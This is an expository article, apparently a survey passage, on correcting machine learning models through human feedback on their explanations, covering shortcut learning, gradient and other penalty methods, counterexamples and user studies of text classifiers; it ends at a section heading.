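# Correcting Machine Learning Models Through Their Explanations: Human Feedback in Text Classification, Recommendation and Reinforcement Learning

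## What does it mean to correct a model through its explanations?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Some systems show the model's output with an explanation of why the model gave it, such as the words or past purchases that most influenced it. People usually just read the explanation, but since the 2010s a line of research has also let them correct it and used their corrections to change the model. This practice has several names. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys it for programs that process language. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed the broader term explanatory interactive learning, for training in which a model repeatedly shows predictions with explanations and a person corrects either one.

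### One message through the loop

Suppose a housing association uses a model to sort its email into complaints and everything else. The model learned from two years of sorted mail, including many messages from one tenant, all of them complaints. The same tenant now writes that the lift has been out of order for three weeks. The model correctly files the message as a complaint, with probability 0.94. The screen also shows how far the probability falls when the program deletes each part of the message in turn. It falls to 0.90 without the words "out of order" and to 0.41 without the sender's address.

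A clerk sees this and objects that the address should not matter. The system converts the objection into a form that training can use, for instance by adding copies of the message with other addresses and the same label, and retrains the model. The association then tests the model on new messages. The most informative are those whose address and content suggest different labels, such as a thank-you note from the same tenant for the repaired lift, or a stranger's report of a flooded cellar. The correction worked if the model files both correctly and handles ordinary mail as well as before. Removing the address from the screen is not enough if the model still files the thank-you note as a complaint.

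*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop as four steps. The system selects an example, explains its prediction, obtains a correction and revises the model. It repeats these steps until the model is good enough or the system reaches its limit on questions.

The clerk gave explanation feedback, a comment on the reasons behind an answer. Label feedback corrects only the answer, which was already right in this case. Teso and Kersting call this situation "right for the wrong reasons". If the clerk had only confirmed the label, the training data would have gained another message in which the address and the category agree, which would have further supported the bad rule. A new label may reveal the error later, when the thank-you note arrives and somebody refiles it, but it won't identify the part of the message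 that caused the mistake.

In some datasets, no number of labels can show a model which of two rules to use, but corrections to its explanations sometimes can. Teso and Kersting used five-by-five-pixel images that count as positive if their four corners share a colour or if the three middle pixels of their top row all differ. Every image satisfies both rules or neither, so the labels fit both equally well. A simple classifier of a type that favours rules using few pixels leaned towards the top-row rule. When a simulated user (a program standing in for a person) marked the pixels that should not count, this classifier moved towards whichever rule the corrections favoured. Another classifier, without that preference for few pixels, barely responded, because it could satisfy the corrections while still mixing the two rules.

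### Shortcuts and faithfulness

The tenant's address is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) start by defining an attribute *a* and a label *y* as a suspect pair when P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The words "out of order" would also meet that condition, so somebody still has to judge which patterns have nothing to do with the task.

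A model may also not use a pattern that exists in its training data. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence contradicts the other, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether classifiers used such cues, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite examples to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, then measured whether the probability of the associated label fell. They tested ten cues on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models trained on the same data. BERT relied on nine of the cues and RoBERTa on six.

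The clerk can object only to what the screen shows, so it matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. If developers train a second program on reasons that people wrote and use it to generate the explanations, these may read well with no guarantee that they match the model's workings. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which is perhaps the worst combination. In the housing office, the harm would be harder to notice. The clerk would see a list of complaint words and find nothing to object to, while the model went on using the address.

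### Three settings, and what people can change

The mail sorter is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A recommender ranks items such as films or products for a particular person, largely from that person's past choices. A reinforcement learning agent learns which actions to take from reward, a number that scores how well things went, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An objection to an explanation means something different for each. The clerk wants the sorter to ignore the address in everybody's mail. A viewer who reads "because you watched three cartoons" may reply that the cartoons were for a nephew, and wants only their own list of films to change. A person watching a warehouse robot brake may learn from an explanation that a shadow on the floor triggered it. The robot's mistake is a bad action rather than a wrong category, and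 it may affect the reward only much later.

The options for correction also depend on the kind of explanation. The screen in the housing office showed a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. With the deletion method the score of part *i* is

*a*ᵢ = *p*(whole message) − *p*(message without part *i*),

which comes to 0.53 for the address and 0.04 for "out of order". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists other ways to compute such scores, among them measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single example (a method called LIME). A person can reject a part, as the clerk did, or reweight it. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, imagine a doctor who sets the influence of a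 raised white blood cell count at 0.8, fever at 0.4 and patient history at 0.2.

Other systems explain an output by showing the similar training examples that contributed most to it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a husky that a model mistakes for a wolf because of a mislabelled training picture. A person can correct that picture's label, or say that an example should have less influence.

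Feature attributions can be hard to interpret even when they are accurate. In an example from Teso and colleagues, the highlighted pixels show a red sports car, but a person can't tell from them whether the output depended on there being a car, on its being a sports car, or on its colour. Explanations built from concepts, meaning properties that people can name, are meant to resolve this ambiguity. A person can reject or reweight a concept and, in some proposals, add one. In an example from Dix and colleagues, a doctor might add "irregular heart rhythm", a concept that lies between the raw heart trace and the diagnosis.

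Finally, an explanation can be a written reason, a sentence or more of ordinary text that a person can rewrite freely. Written reasons let people express the most, but they are the hardest to feed back into training. Dix and colleagues note that free text may introduce new terms or whole rules, and that even finding these in the text is a problem.

### Reasons from the model and reasons from people

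The clerk was reacting to an explanation from the system, but people can also offer reasons unprompted. In an example from Dix and colleagues, a recruiter marks a CV as a good fit for an academic job and gives the candidate's PhD and many publications as the reason. Such a reason, whether a marked part of the input or a short text, is called a rationale. A recruiter who writes rationales from scratch can't see what the model currently depends on, and may explain at length things it already handles well. The clerk could target an actual fault in the model, but only one that the explanation showed.

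Researchers disagree about whether to collect right reasons or wrong ones. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising a model for wrong reasons does not necessarily teach it the right ones, and that people can state the right reason far more easily than list every possible mistake. Friedrich and colleagues think wrong reasons are easier to identify, since the part of an image that matters is usually much smaller than the part that does not. They add that rewarding the right reason does not guarantee that the model drops the wrong one.

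Their experiments support this to some extent. They added misleading patches to pictures of clothing, so that an uncorrected model scored 58.3% on clean test pictures. The only method they tested that rewards attention to relevant regions scored 58.2%, while the methods that penalise attention to irrelevant regions scored between 76.7% and 89.4%. On handwritten digits, though, the rewarding method did nearly as well as the rest, and a single method is weak evidence about a whole approach. The housing office example suggests that both sides are partly right. The clerk spots the bad cue immediately, but banning the address doesn't determine what the model will use instead, which could easily be the tenant's signature.

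### Exploring, asking and changing

Much of what is called "interactive explanation" does not change the model. People often use it to explore, opening up parts of an explanation or varying the input to see what happens. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checking a language model's reasoning found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% with ordinary text. People can also ask follow-up questions. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) reports that conversations about an explanation improved comprehension, acceptance and trust. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) built a system that adapts explanations to the user without changing the model, by answering "What if?" questions and letting users choose which facts an explanation may mention.

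*Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz's review of explanation interfaces, distinguishes dialogue, which leaves the system's behaviour unchanged, from control, which changes it. Correcting a model through its explanations is control in this sense. The distinction is easy to miss when reading the evidence. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 user studies by Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), found that interactive explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI but took more time. This result is about people working with a system, and it doesn't show whether their corrections would improve the model.

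### What the feedback is for

People may use feedback on explanations to make a model more accurate, rid it of a particular shortcut, fit it to a particular person, or understand the system better and trust it as much as is warranted. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines these differences precisely by treating an explanation as information for a decision and scoring the decision's outcome. For a developer repairing a model, the score is the repaired model's accuracy on new data. An auditor's task is to name the bias in the training data, so an explanation could serve an auditor well even if nobody knew how to remove the bias.

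Removing a shortcut often raises accuracy, but not always. When Friedrich and colleagues planted misleading patches in pictures of handwritten digits, one correction method raised accuracy on clean pictures from 78.9% to 98.8%. On ISIC19, a collection of skin photographs, a method cut the model's measured focus on irrelevant regions from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Those figures may overstate the drop in focus, because the method trains against the same kind of explanation that produced them. When measured with LIME, the focus on irrelevant regions fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. Removing a shortcut may even lower accuracy if the test data contain it too, because a model that uses the shortcut will score well on them.

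Personal fit can conflict with both. A caseworker assigned to the tenant with the broken lift might want every message from that address flagged, whatever it says. The address is a good cue for the caseworker, so the clerk's correction would make the model less useful to them.

Better understanding also does not necessarily make people more satisfied. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which have the form of a reason but no useful content. Average error fell by 14.5% between practice and testing in the group with actionable explanations and by 9.3% in the placebic group, but satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly between the groups.

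A good explanation should lower users' trust in a model that has learned the wrong rule. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions and labels three times. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations settled on the correct rule and fell to 12% when they never did. The study is very small, but the fall to 12% is the desired effect.

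People's sense that a system is improving is unreliable. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had participants review a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some corrected its answers, some also corrected the words it highlighted, and some gave no feedback. The first two groups were falsely told that the classifier was updating between rounds, but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. In two experiments, the first with 144 online workers and the second with 94 students, participants rated the classifier as more accurate in the last round than in the first. Those who gave no feedback perceived the same improvement, so correcting the classifier cannot explain it.

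## How is a comment on an explanation turned into a change in the model?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to minimise a quantity called the loss. The loss normally measures only how far the model's answers are from the labels, so it doesn't reflect a person's objection to an explanation, such as "the address should not matter". Developers have two main ways to include such an objection in training. They can add examples in which the address no longer predicts the label, or add a term to the loss that grows when the model relies on the address.

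### Select, explain, obtain, revise

Friedrich and colleagues call the four steps of their typology Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise. A decision at one step limits what is possible at the next.

The choice of examples determines which faults a person sees. The system can pick examples at random, let a person pick them, or look for those on which the model is least certain. The last method is common in active learning, which saves labour by asking people to label only the most informative examples. Choosing uncertain examples works well for label feedback, because an uncertain model is often wrong, but it is a poor way to find shortcuts. The mail sorter gave the tenant's message a probability of 0.94, so a search for uncertain cases would probably have missed it.

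The choice of explanation method limits which models can be used. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model. Input gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input, so they need a differentiable model, such as a neural network. Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps over images, needs a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

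A comment usually enters training as a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each part of the input, where a 1 marks a part the model should ignore. Masks are convenient but can't express much. For example, *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) gives "color is not relevant for this classification" as a comment that its method cannot use. The final step, revision, retrains the model on the enlarged dataset or with the added loss term.

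### Corrections as new examples

Teso and Kersting's CAIPI method, which uses LIME explanations, turns corrections into training examples. It starts with a pool of unlabelled examples and a model trained on a small labelled set, then repeats five steps.

1. The program picks an example from the pool.
2. The model predicts its label, and LIME explains the prediction. LIME fits its simple imitation of the model, here a weighted sum, to the model's outputs on many altered versions of the example. Only a few parts, at most *k*, may have a weight other than zero.
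3. A person looks at the prediction and the explanation. If both are right, the person does nothing. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it, and CAIPI does not ask about the explanation. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that LIME gave weight to and that should not count.
4. For each marked part, the program makes *c* copies of the example. The copies keep the label and everything else, but the marked part gets a random value, some chosen alternative, or the value it has in another training example of the same class.
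5. The program adds the example and its copies to the labelled set and retrains the model.

Three marked parts with *c* = 5 would therefore add 15 copies. Teso and Kersting call these counterexamples because they contradict the rule the person objected to. A copy only reinforces the shortcut if the replacement value is the same as the original. This would happen if all the complaints in the housing association's mail came from one tenant and the new address were borrowed from another complaint. A random address would avoid this.

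The reason that the copies work is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two inputs, where only *x*₁ should matter. The classifier computes a score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and training requires every positive example to score at least 1. Take two copies of a positive example that share *x*₁ but have different values *x*₂ and *x*₂′. If both score exactly 1, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

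*w*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₂′) = 0,

so *w*₂ must be zero and the classifier can no longer use the second input. Copies that score well above 1 impose no such condition, so in practice the counterexamples push *w*₂ towards zero without guaranteeing that it gets there.

Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the label in training but was random in testing. Without corrections, a neural network reached 97% accuracy on the training pictures and 48% on the test pictures. One counterexample per training picture raised test accuracy to 82%, three raised it to 85%, and five did no better than three. These gains are large, but a simulated user corrected every training picture without a mistake, which no person would do.

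In a second test, closer to the intended use, the program sorted posts from two internet newsgroups, one on atheism and one on Christianity, and chose the posts the model was least certain about. Corrections made the explanations consistently better than labels alone did. However, the explanations were judged against a statistical procedure that selected about a fifth of the words as relevant, so this result is little evidence of how well they would match the words a reader would have marked. With text, people can also edit the weights of words directly instead of using the copies.

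Early in training, a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that these could confuse people and suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds of labelling.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the data alone and changed the loss. Suppose that the model gives class *k* the probability *p*ₖ, and that the mask entry *A*ⱼ is 1 if part *j* of the input should not count and 0 if it may. For each example, the loss gains the term

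λ₁ Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ⱼ Σₖ log *p*ₖ)².

The inner sum adds the logarithms of all the class probabilities. The derivative measures how fast that sum changes when part *j* of the input changes slightly. Multiplying by the mask removes the parts nobody objected to, and squaring makes influence in either direction count. The constant λ₁ sets how much right reasons matter relative to right answers.

Ross and colleagues decided against the opposite approach, making the gradients large where the input is relevant, because even relevant parts should have small gradients when an example is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients ought to be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked parts, since people's masks may be imprecise. Input gradients are also fast to compute, which matters because training needs a fresh explanation of every marked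 example on each pass through the data. On a laptop, an input gradient for a picture of a digit took 0.000045 seconds, compared with 1.54 seconds for a LIME explanation.

The formula is easier to understand with two classes and a simple model. Let *p* be the mail sorter's probability that a message is a complaint, and let *x* represent the tenant's address. Suppose the sorter is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and gives the address the weight *w*. Then

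∂ log *p* / ∂*x* = (1 − *p*)*w*,

∂ log(1 − *p*) / ∂*x* = −*pw*,

and the sum is (1 − 2*p*)*w*. With *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 2, this gives −1.6, and the squared penalty is 2.56 before multiplication by λ₁. At *p* = 0.5 the penalty is zero, however large *w* may be.

The probability responds to the address at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*w*, which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.18 when *p* is 0.9. The penalty therefore vanishes for borderline messages, where the address can most easily tip the decision, and is large where the model is confident. This does little harm in logistic regression because all messages share the same *w*, so the penalty on confident messages also reduces it for borderline ones. In a neural network, the gradient can differ from one input to the next, so a low penalty on the marked examples is weaker evidence about the rest.

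Training can also reduce the penalty without changing *w*. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while *w* stays at 2, the penalty drops from 2.56 to 0.16. The ordinary loss, −log *p*, rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the total loss still falls if λ₁ is large enough. A better solution is to bring *w* close to zero and base the prediction on the words about the lift, which keeps *p* at 0.9 and removes the penalty. Whether training reaches this solution depends on λ₁ and on whether those words are informative enough. With more than two classes, the penalty also vanishes when the model gives every class the same probability. Ross and colleagues observed that when λ₁ was much too large, their network did no better than random guessing.

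A penalty on the predicted class alone would have a worse blind spot, because it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The gradient it penalizes would be (1 − *p*)*w*, or 0.2 in the example, which gives a squared value of only 0.04. A model that has learned a shortcut tends to be confident on its training data, so this penalty would almost disappear where the correction is needed. Ross and colleagues tried both versions and found the sum over classes slightly more stable.

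λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally set such constants by checking accuracy on held-out data, and if those data contain the same shortcut, the uncorrected model scores better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss, and report that a value ten times too large or too small makes little difference.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with patches like those in the clothing pictures. The uncorrected network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With masks over the patches, it matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits. They also created the five-by-five-pixel images that Teso and Kersting later used, in which two rules fit the labels equally well. Without masks, the network always learned the rule about the corners. Masks over the corners of about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made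 it learn the other rule instead. Only 50 masks were needed if every training batch included some masked images.

Ross and colleagues also describe a procedure for cases where nobody can supply masks. The program trains a model, marks the parts of each input with the largest gradients, and trains another model to avoid them. After several rounds, an expert can choose among models that rely on different cues. On the digits with patches, one repetition restored normal accuracy. The expert only has to compare a few finished models, but must still be able to recognise the right one.

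### The same idea with other explanations

An input gradient scores every pixel separately, and single pixels mean little to people. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) instead applied the penalty to the network's last convolutional layer. This layer represents the picture as a coarse grid whose cells respond to larger shapes. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at this layer to weigh the cells and draws the result as a heat map. The penalty's formula stays almost the same, with grid cells in place of pixels, and a person only has to mark a region. But the program must enlarge the coarse map to the size of the picture, which makes it hard to tell precisely what the map highlights.

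Gradient penalties also take a lot of computation and memory, because training has to compute the gradient of a gradient. Even the simplest version more than doubles the memory needed. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with contextual decomposition, which splits the numbers in each layer into a share β that comes from a chosen group of input parts and a remainder γ. At the output, β + γ equals the score that the model converts into a probability. The program computes the split alongside the prediction, and training adds a term to the loss for the distance between β and a target. A person supplies the group and the target, which is usually zero. The method works with any neural network for which the split is defined, and developers can freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few.

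Working with groups of features allows corrections that a mask over a region can't express. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in testing. A single pixel can show a digit's colour but not its shape, so they penalised the contribution of single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still poor but better than the 10% expected from random guessing. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%.

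The target can also be a nonzero importance. On data about which defendants reoffend, Rieger and colleagues trained a model to give race and its interactions more importance, so that it could learn how other attributes, such as age, differ between groups. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the model wrongly recommended for prison fell from 47% to 39%. Hiding race from the model only reduced it to 44%. Accuracy stayed about the same.

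Their results on skin photographs are harder to judge. About half of the harmless lesions in the collection had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to mark individual pictures. On test pictures without patches, the decomposition penalty raised the F1 score, which falls with missed cancers and false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.61. Discarding the training pictures with patches gave 0.59. The gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, but memory limits had forced Rieger and colleagues to run it in small batches with little tuning. Friedrich and colleagues later found that it lowered accuracy only slightly on a similar collection, from the uncorrected model's 88.4% to 88.1%.

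Shao and colleagues based their penalty on influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if one training example were slightly different. An input gradient, by contrast, measures how the output of a fixed model changes with the input. The exact influence calculation includes the inverse of a large matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Shao and colleagues replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves a second derivative of the loss, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the parameters. They multiplied the result by the input gradient and the mask and squared the product. The model has to be twice differentiable because the penalty includes a second derivative.

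The person supplies a mask as before, but it may also contain −1 for parts the model should rely on. The published formula squares the mask along with everything else, which would give −1 and 1 the same effect, so the sign presumably enters the calculation some other way.

Shao and colleagues report that models learn faster with influence functions than with the gradient penalty and need little extra computing time, nine minutes instead of seven on digits with patches. Their network was tiny, with hidden layers of ten and five units. Friedrich and colleagues used larger networks and found that influence functions required huge resources and made training unstable.

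A test on photographs of horses and dogs gave mixed results. Many of the horse pictures carry a source tag in one corner, and the uncorrected network relied on it. Shao and colleagues scrambled either the part of each picture that the mask marked as irrelevant or everything else. A well-corrected network should be accurate in the first case and inaccurate in the second. With the influence penalty, accuracy was 84% with the irrelevant part scrambled and 76% with the rest scrambled. With the gradient penalty, it was 81% and 65%. The influence penalty produced the more accurate model, but by this test the gradient penalty did more to stop the network from using the tag. On pictures of diseased leaves, the influence penalty did better in both cases, with accuracies of 62% and 51%, compared with 54% and 54% for the gradient penalty.

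### Sugar beet leaves

The leaf pictures came from Schramowski and colleagues, who wanted to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves exposed to *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot. They cut discs from the leaves, laid them on a nutrient gel and photographed them on five consecutive days with a camera that records many narrow bands of light, some beyond the visible range. Of the 2,410 samples, 504 were healthy and 1,906 were infected, but only about half of the infected ones had visible spots. They kept all pictures of a disc in the same set, either training or test, so that the network could not score well by recognising individual discs.

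The network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 99%, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Grad-CAM maps showed that its predictions for infected leaves relied on the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel under infected leaves did reflect light slightly differently, so the cue was real, but it would be useless in a field.

A plant physiologist examined the predictions and explanations, and decided that the background is always a wrong reason for a prediction. A program turned this rule into a mask for each picture, with zeros on the leaf and ones everywhere else. The researchers then retrained the network from its original starting point with the Grad-CAM penalty. This is much less interactive than the four-step loop suggests. One expert judgement was enough because the rule applied to every picture and the program could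 find the leaf.

After the correction, accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell to 95%, which isn't necessarily a loss because those pictures still contained the gel. Schramowski and colleagues had no test set without this shortcut, so they replaced the background of the test pictures with a uniform value. When they used the average of the background regions, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average of whole pictures, the original network scored 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one 82%. Some of the original network's errors may have occurred because pictures with blank backgrounds look unlike anything in the training data. But the corrected network did better with both replacements, which is evidence that the correction changed its behaviour as well as its heat maps.

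The correction failed on ordinary colour versions of the same pictures. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 and never got a network that fully ignored the background. The network that was successfully corrected relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour photographs lack. Keeping a network from using the gel helps only if it can get enough information from the leaf.

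### Six methods on the same task

The inventors of each method designed the experiments that accompanied it. Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods under the same conditions: counterexamples, the four penalties, and HINT, which rewards attention to relevant regions. They used the digit and clothing pictures with misleading patches, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing in each dataset, and averaged the results of five runs of a simple convolutional network. A program made all the masks from the known positions of the patches or objects, so no people took part.

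Friedrich and colleagues tested correct masks and two kinds that imitated the feedback of careless users. Incomplete masks covered only half of the right area, and arbitrary masks covered a rectangle containing neither the patch nor the object. The table gives the change in test accuracy from the uncorrected model, in percentage points, first for digits and then for clothing.

| Method | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
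|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 / +31.1 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +3.3 / +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 / +20.3 | +9.5 / +12.4 | −4.2 / +7.9 |
| Influence penalty | +20.2 / +29.3 | +17.2 / +16.0 | −22.1 / −37.3 |
| Decomposition penalty | +18.2 / +18.4 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +17.8 / +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 / −0.1 | +17.7 / +21.0 | +4.1 / −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 / +29.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 |

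Arbitrary masks contain no useful information, so they should not affect the model. But the decomposition penalty improved the digit model almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, so its benefit there can't have come from the content of the feedback. Friedrich and colleagues question the penalty's reliability for this reason. With the influence penalty, arbitrary masks instead ruined the model.

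Friedrich and colleagues report that incomplete feedback works nearly as well as correct feedback. This holds for the gradient penalty on digits, but counterexamples lost most of their benefit because the copies still contained half of the patch. On clothing, half of the mask strangely helped HINT a great deal, while the whole mask did not help at all.

The gradient penalty needed a few dozen masks to overcome the patches, while the counterexample method needed considerably more feedback. In another test, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model without corrections for 50 passes through the data before switching a method on. This matches practice, where people usually discover a shortcut in a finished model. Four methods restored accuracy, but the decomposition and influence penalties did not. Overall, the oldest and simplest penalty performed best.

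After Friedrich and colleagues penalised attention to the coloured patches in the skin photographs, heat maps showed that the corrected network was also using dark corners in the pictures, a shortcut they had not known about. Removing it would require another round of human feedback and correction.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Corner patches are easy to mask, and newer work has looked at harder cases. *Machine Learning from Explanations* describes a method for training models on the right reasons. It reports higher accuracy than a gradient penalty on three datasets with planted shortcuts, at every training set size tested.

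In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to each class, or a colour tint over the whole image. They varied how reliably the shortcut predicted the label, then tested the models on pictures where the shortcut was random. The feedback was always a mask of the clothing. Two methods used the mask to penalise or redirect the model's input gradients. Two others used it to make new training pictures. One of these trained the model to classify the clothing with everything else removed, and the other discouraged confident answers when the clothing was missing.

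Training on the isolated clothing worked best, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 percentage points. The gradient-based methods gained at most 1.6 points, although they made the explanations look considerably better. A corrected explanation may therefore leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. All the gains were small when the shortcut was weak, since there was little to correct. Combining the methods did not combine their gains, and it often reduced accuracy on pictures that still contained the shortcut.

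The tint was the hardest case for training on isolated clothing. Cutting out the background removes a corner square, but a tint also colours the clothing, so the shortcut remains in the new pictures. Rieger and colleagues' coloured digits posed the same difficulty. A person can't separate the shortcut from the evidence by marking a region when both occupy the same pixels.

Even these modest gains may be overstated. For each method, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the correction strength that gave the highest accuracy on test pictures with random shortcuts. People repairing a real model seldom have such pictures. Schramowski and colleagues had none, and they chose λ₁ by looking at the heat maps.

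## How do people correct text classifiers by changing the words they rely on?

Programs supplied most of the corrections in the experiments on pictures, but work on text has relied more on people, partly because anyone who can read an email can judge which of its words relate to its topic. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed 15 studies that used explanations to help repair language-processing models. Thirteen dealt with text classification, and ten collected feedback from real participants. The most common feedback was words or their weights, collected in seven studies. Three studies collected only labels, and the rest used rarer forms such as rules, written reasoning or scores for training examples.

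### Sorting Enron's email

Knowing what corrections people would give if nothing restricted them helps in deciding which kinds a system should accept. *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) describes a study of this with 13 students who had no background in computer science. The study used 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had filed in four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Each student received the emails on paper, one at a time, with the folder a program had predicted and an explanation of the prediction. The students thought aloud as they worked, and they could write on the sheets, cross things out and spread the sheets over a table.

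Every student saw three kinds of explanation. One was a rule, such as putting a message in the Resume folder if it came from Toni Graham. Another listed up to five words in the message that most favoured the folder and up to five that counted most against it. The third showed a similar email from the training data, the one whose removal would have lowered the folder's score the most.

Nine of the 13 students ranked the rules as the easiest to understand. The students had serious trouble with the similar emails, and only four could work out where a program that reasoned this way would file a new message. The word lists were fairly clear except for the words that counted against the folder, which nobody liked.

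The rule about Toni Graham relies on the same kind of cue as the tenant's address in the housing office, yet one student called it "a really good filter". The student may have been right, since Graham's messages were about job postings, but the explanation did not show whether the pattern would hold in later mail.

The students made 331 suggestions, which Stumpf and colleagues sorted by the change they called for.

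| Suggested change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a word | 53% | Use "changes" and "policy" for Enron News |
| Change a word's weight | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Treat forms of the same word as one |
| Combine words | 5% | Look for a first and last name together |
| Use relations between messages or people | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
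| Other | 16% | Allow rules to contain "not" |

Existing algorithms could have used about half of these suggestions. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that 27% would be fairly easy to include, because they concerned words, weights or combinations and required only knowledge of English that a program could get from dictionaries or large text collections. Another 24% were of the same types but depended on common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" relates to résumés. Most of the others needed new research. For example, one student wanted a message in Enron News because the company's chairman had sent it, but the program had no information about who held which job.

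The students also made mistakes. They overruled the program on 28% of the messages and were wrong in about a fifth of those cases, judging by where the employee had filed the messages. Any method that learns from such feedback has to tolerate some errors.

### Two ways to use the same words

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) later tested whether the students' suggestions would have made the program more accurate. They fed the students' comments on words and weights to a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. They used only the Personal and Enron News folders. They trained the classifier on 50 emails, gave it a student's feedback on up to 11 more, and tested it on 371 others. For comparison, they gave another copy only the students' corrected labels.

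Their first method turned the comments into constraints. If a student rejected a word, the program deleted it. If a student stressed a word, training had to give it a positive weight for that folder and make it a better indicator than the ten strongest words the student hadn't chosen. Compared with using labels alone, this lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the comments came from the word lists and about three points when they came from the similar emails. Students often named obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which the classifier had already learned. Some students named too few words to make a difference, and some constraints forced the other weights to poor values.

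The second method used the students' words to label more mail. For each folder, the program listed the words a student had called important. It then scored each folder for every unsorted message by counting the folder's listed words in the message and weighting the count by the classifier's confidence in that folder. The program added the ten messages with the clearest top-scoring folder to the training set, labeled with that folder.

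This raised average accuracy from 64% to 77% when students commented on the word lists, and 11 of the 13 students' classifiers improved. When students commented on the similar emails, 7 of 12 classifiers improved and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Stumpf and colleagues also tried a standard method that uses unsorted mail without any words from the students. It brought no gain, so the unsorted mail alone can't explain the improvement.

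The 77% is barely better than the 76% a program would have scored by putting every message in Personal, where 283 of the 371 test messages belonged. The method helped most when a classifier did badly with labels alone. Four students' classifiers scored only 44% this way, and the students' words raised them to between 71% and 81%. Comparing the two methods is still informative, because they used the same comments in different ways.

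### EluciDebug

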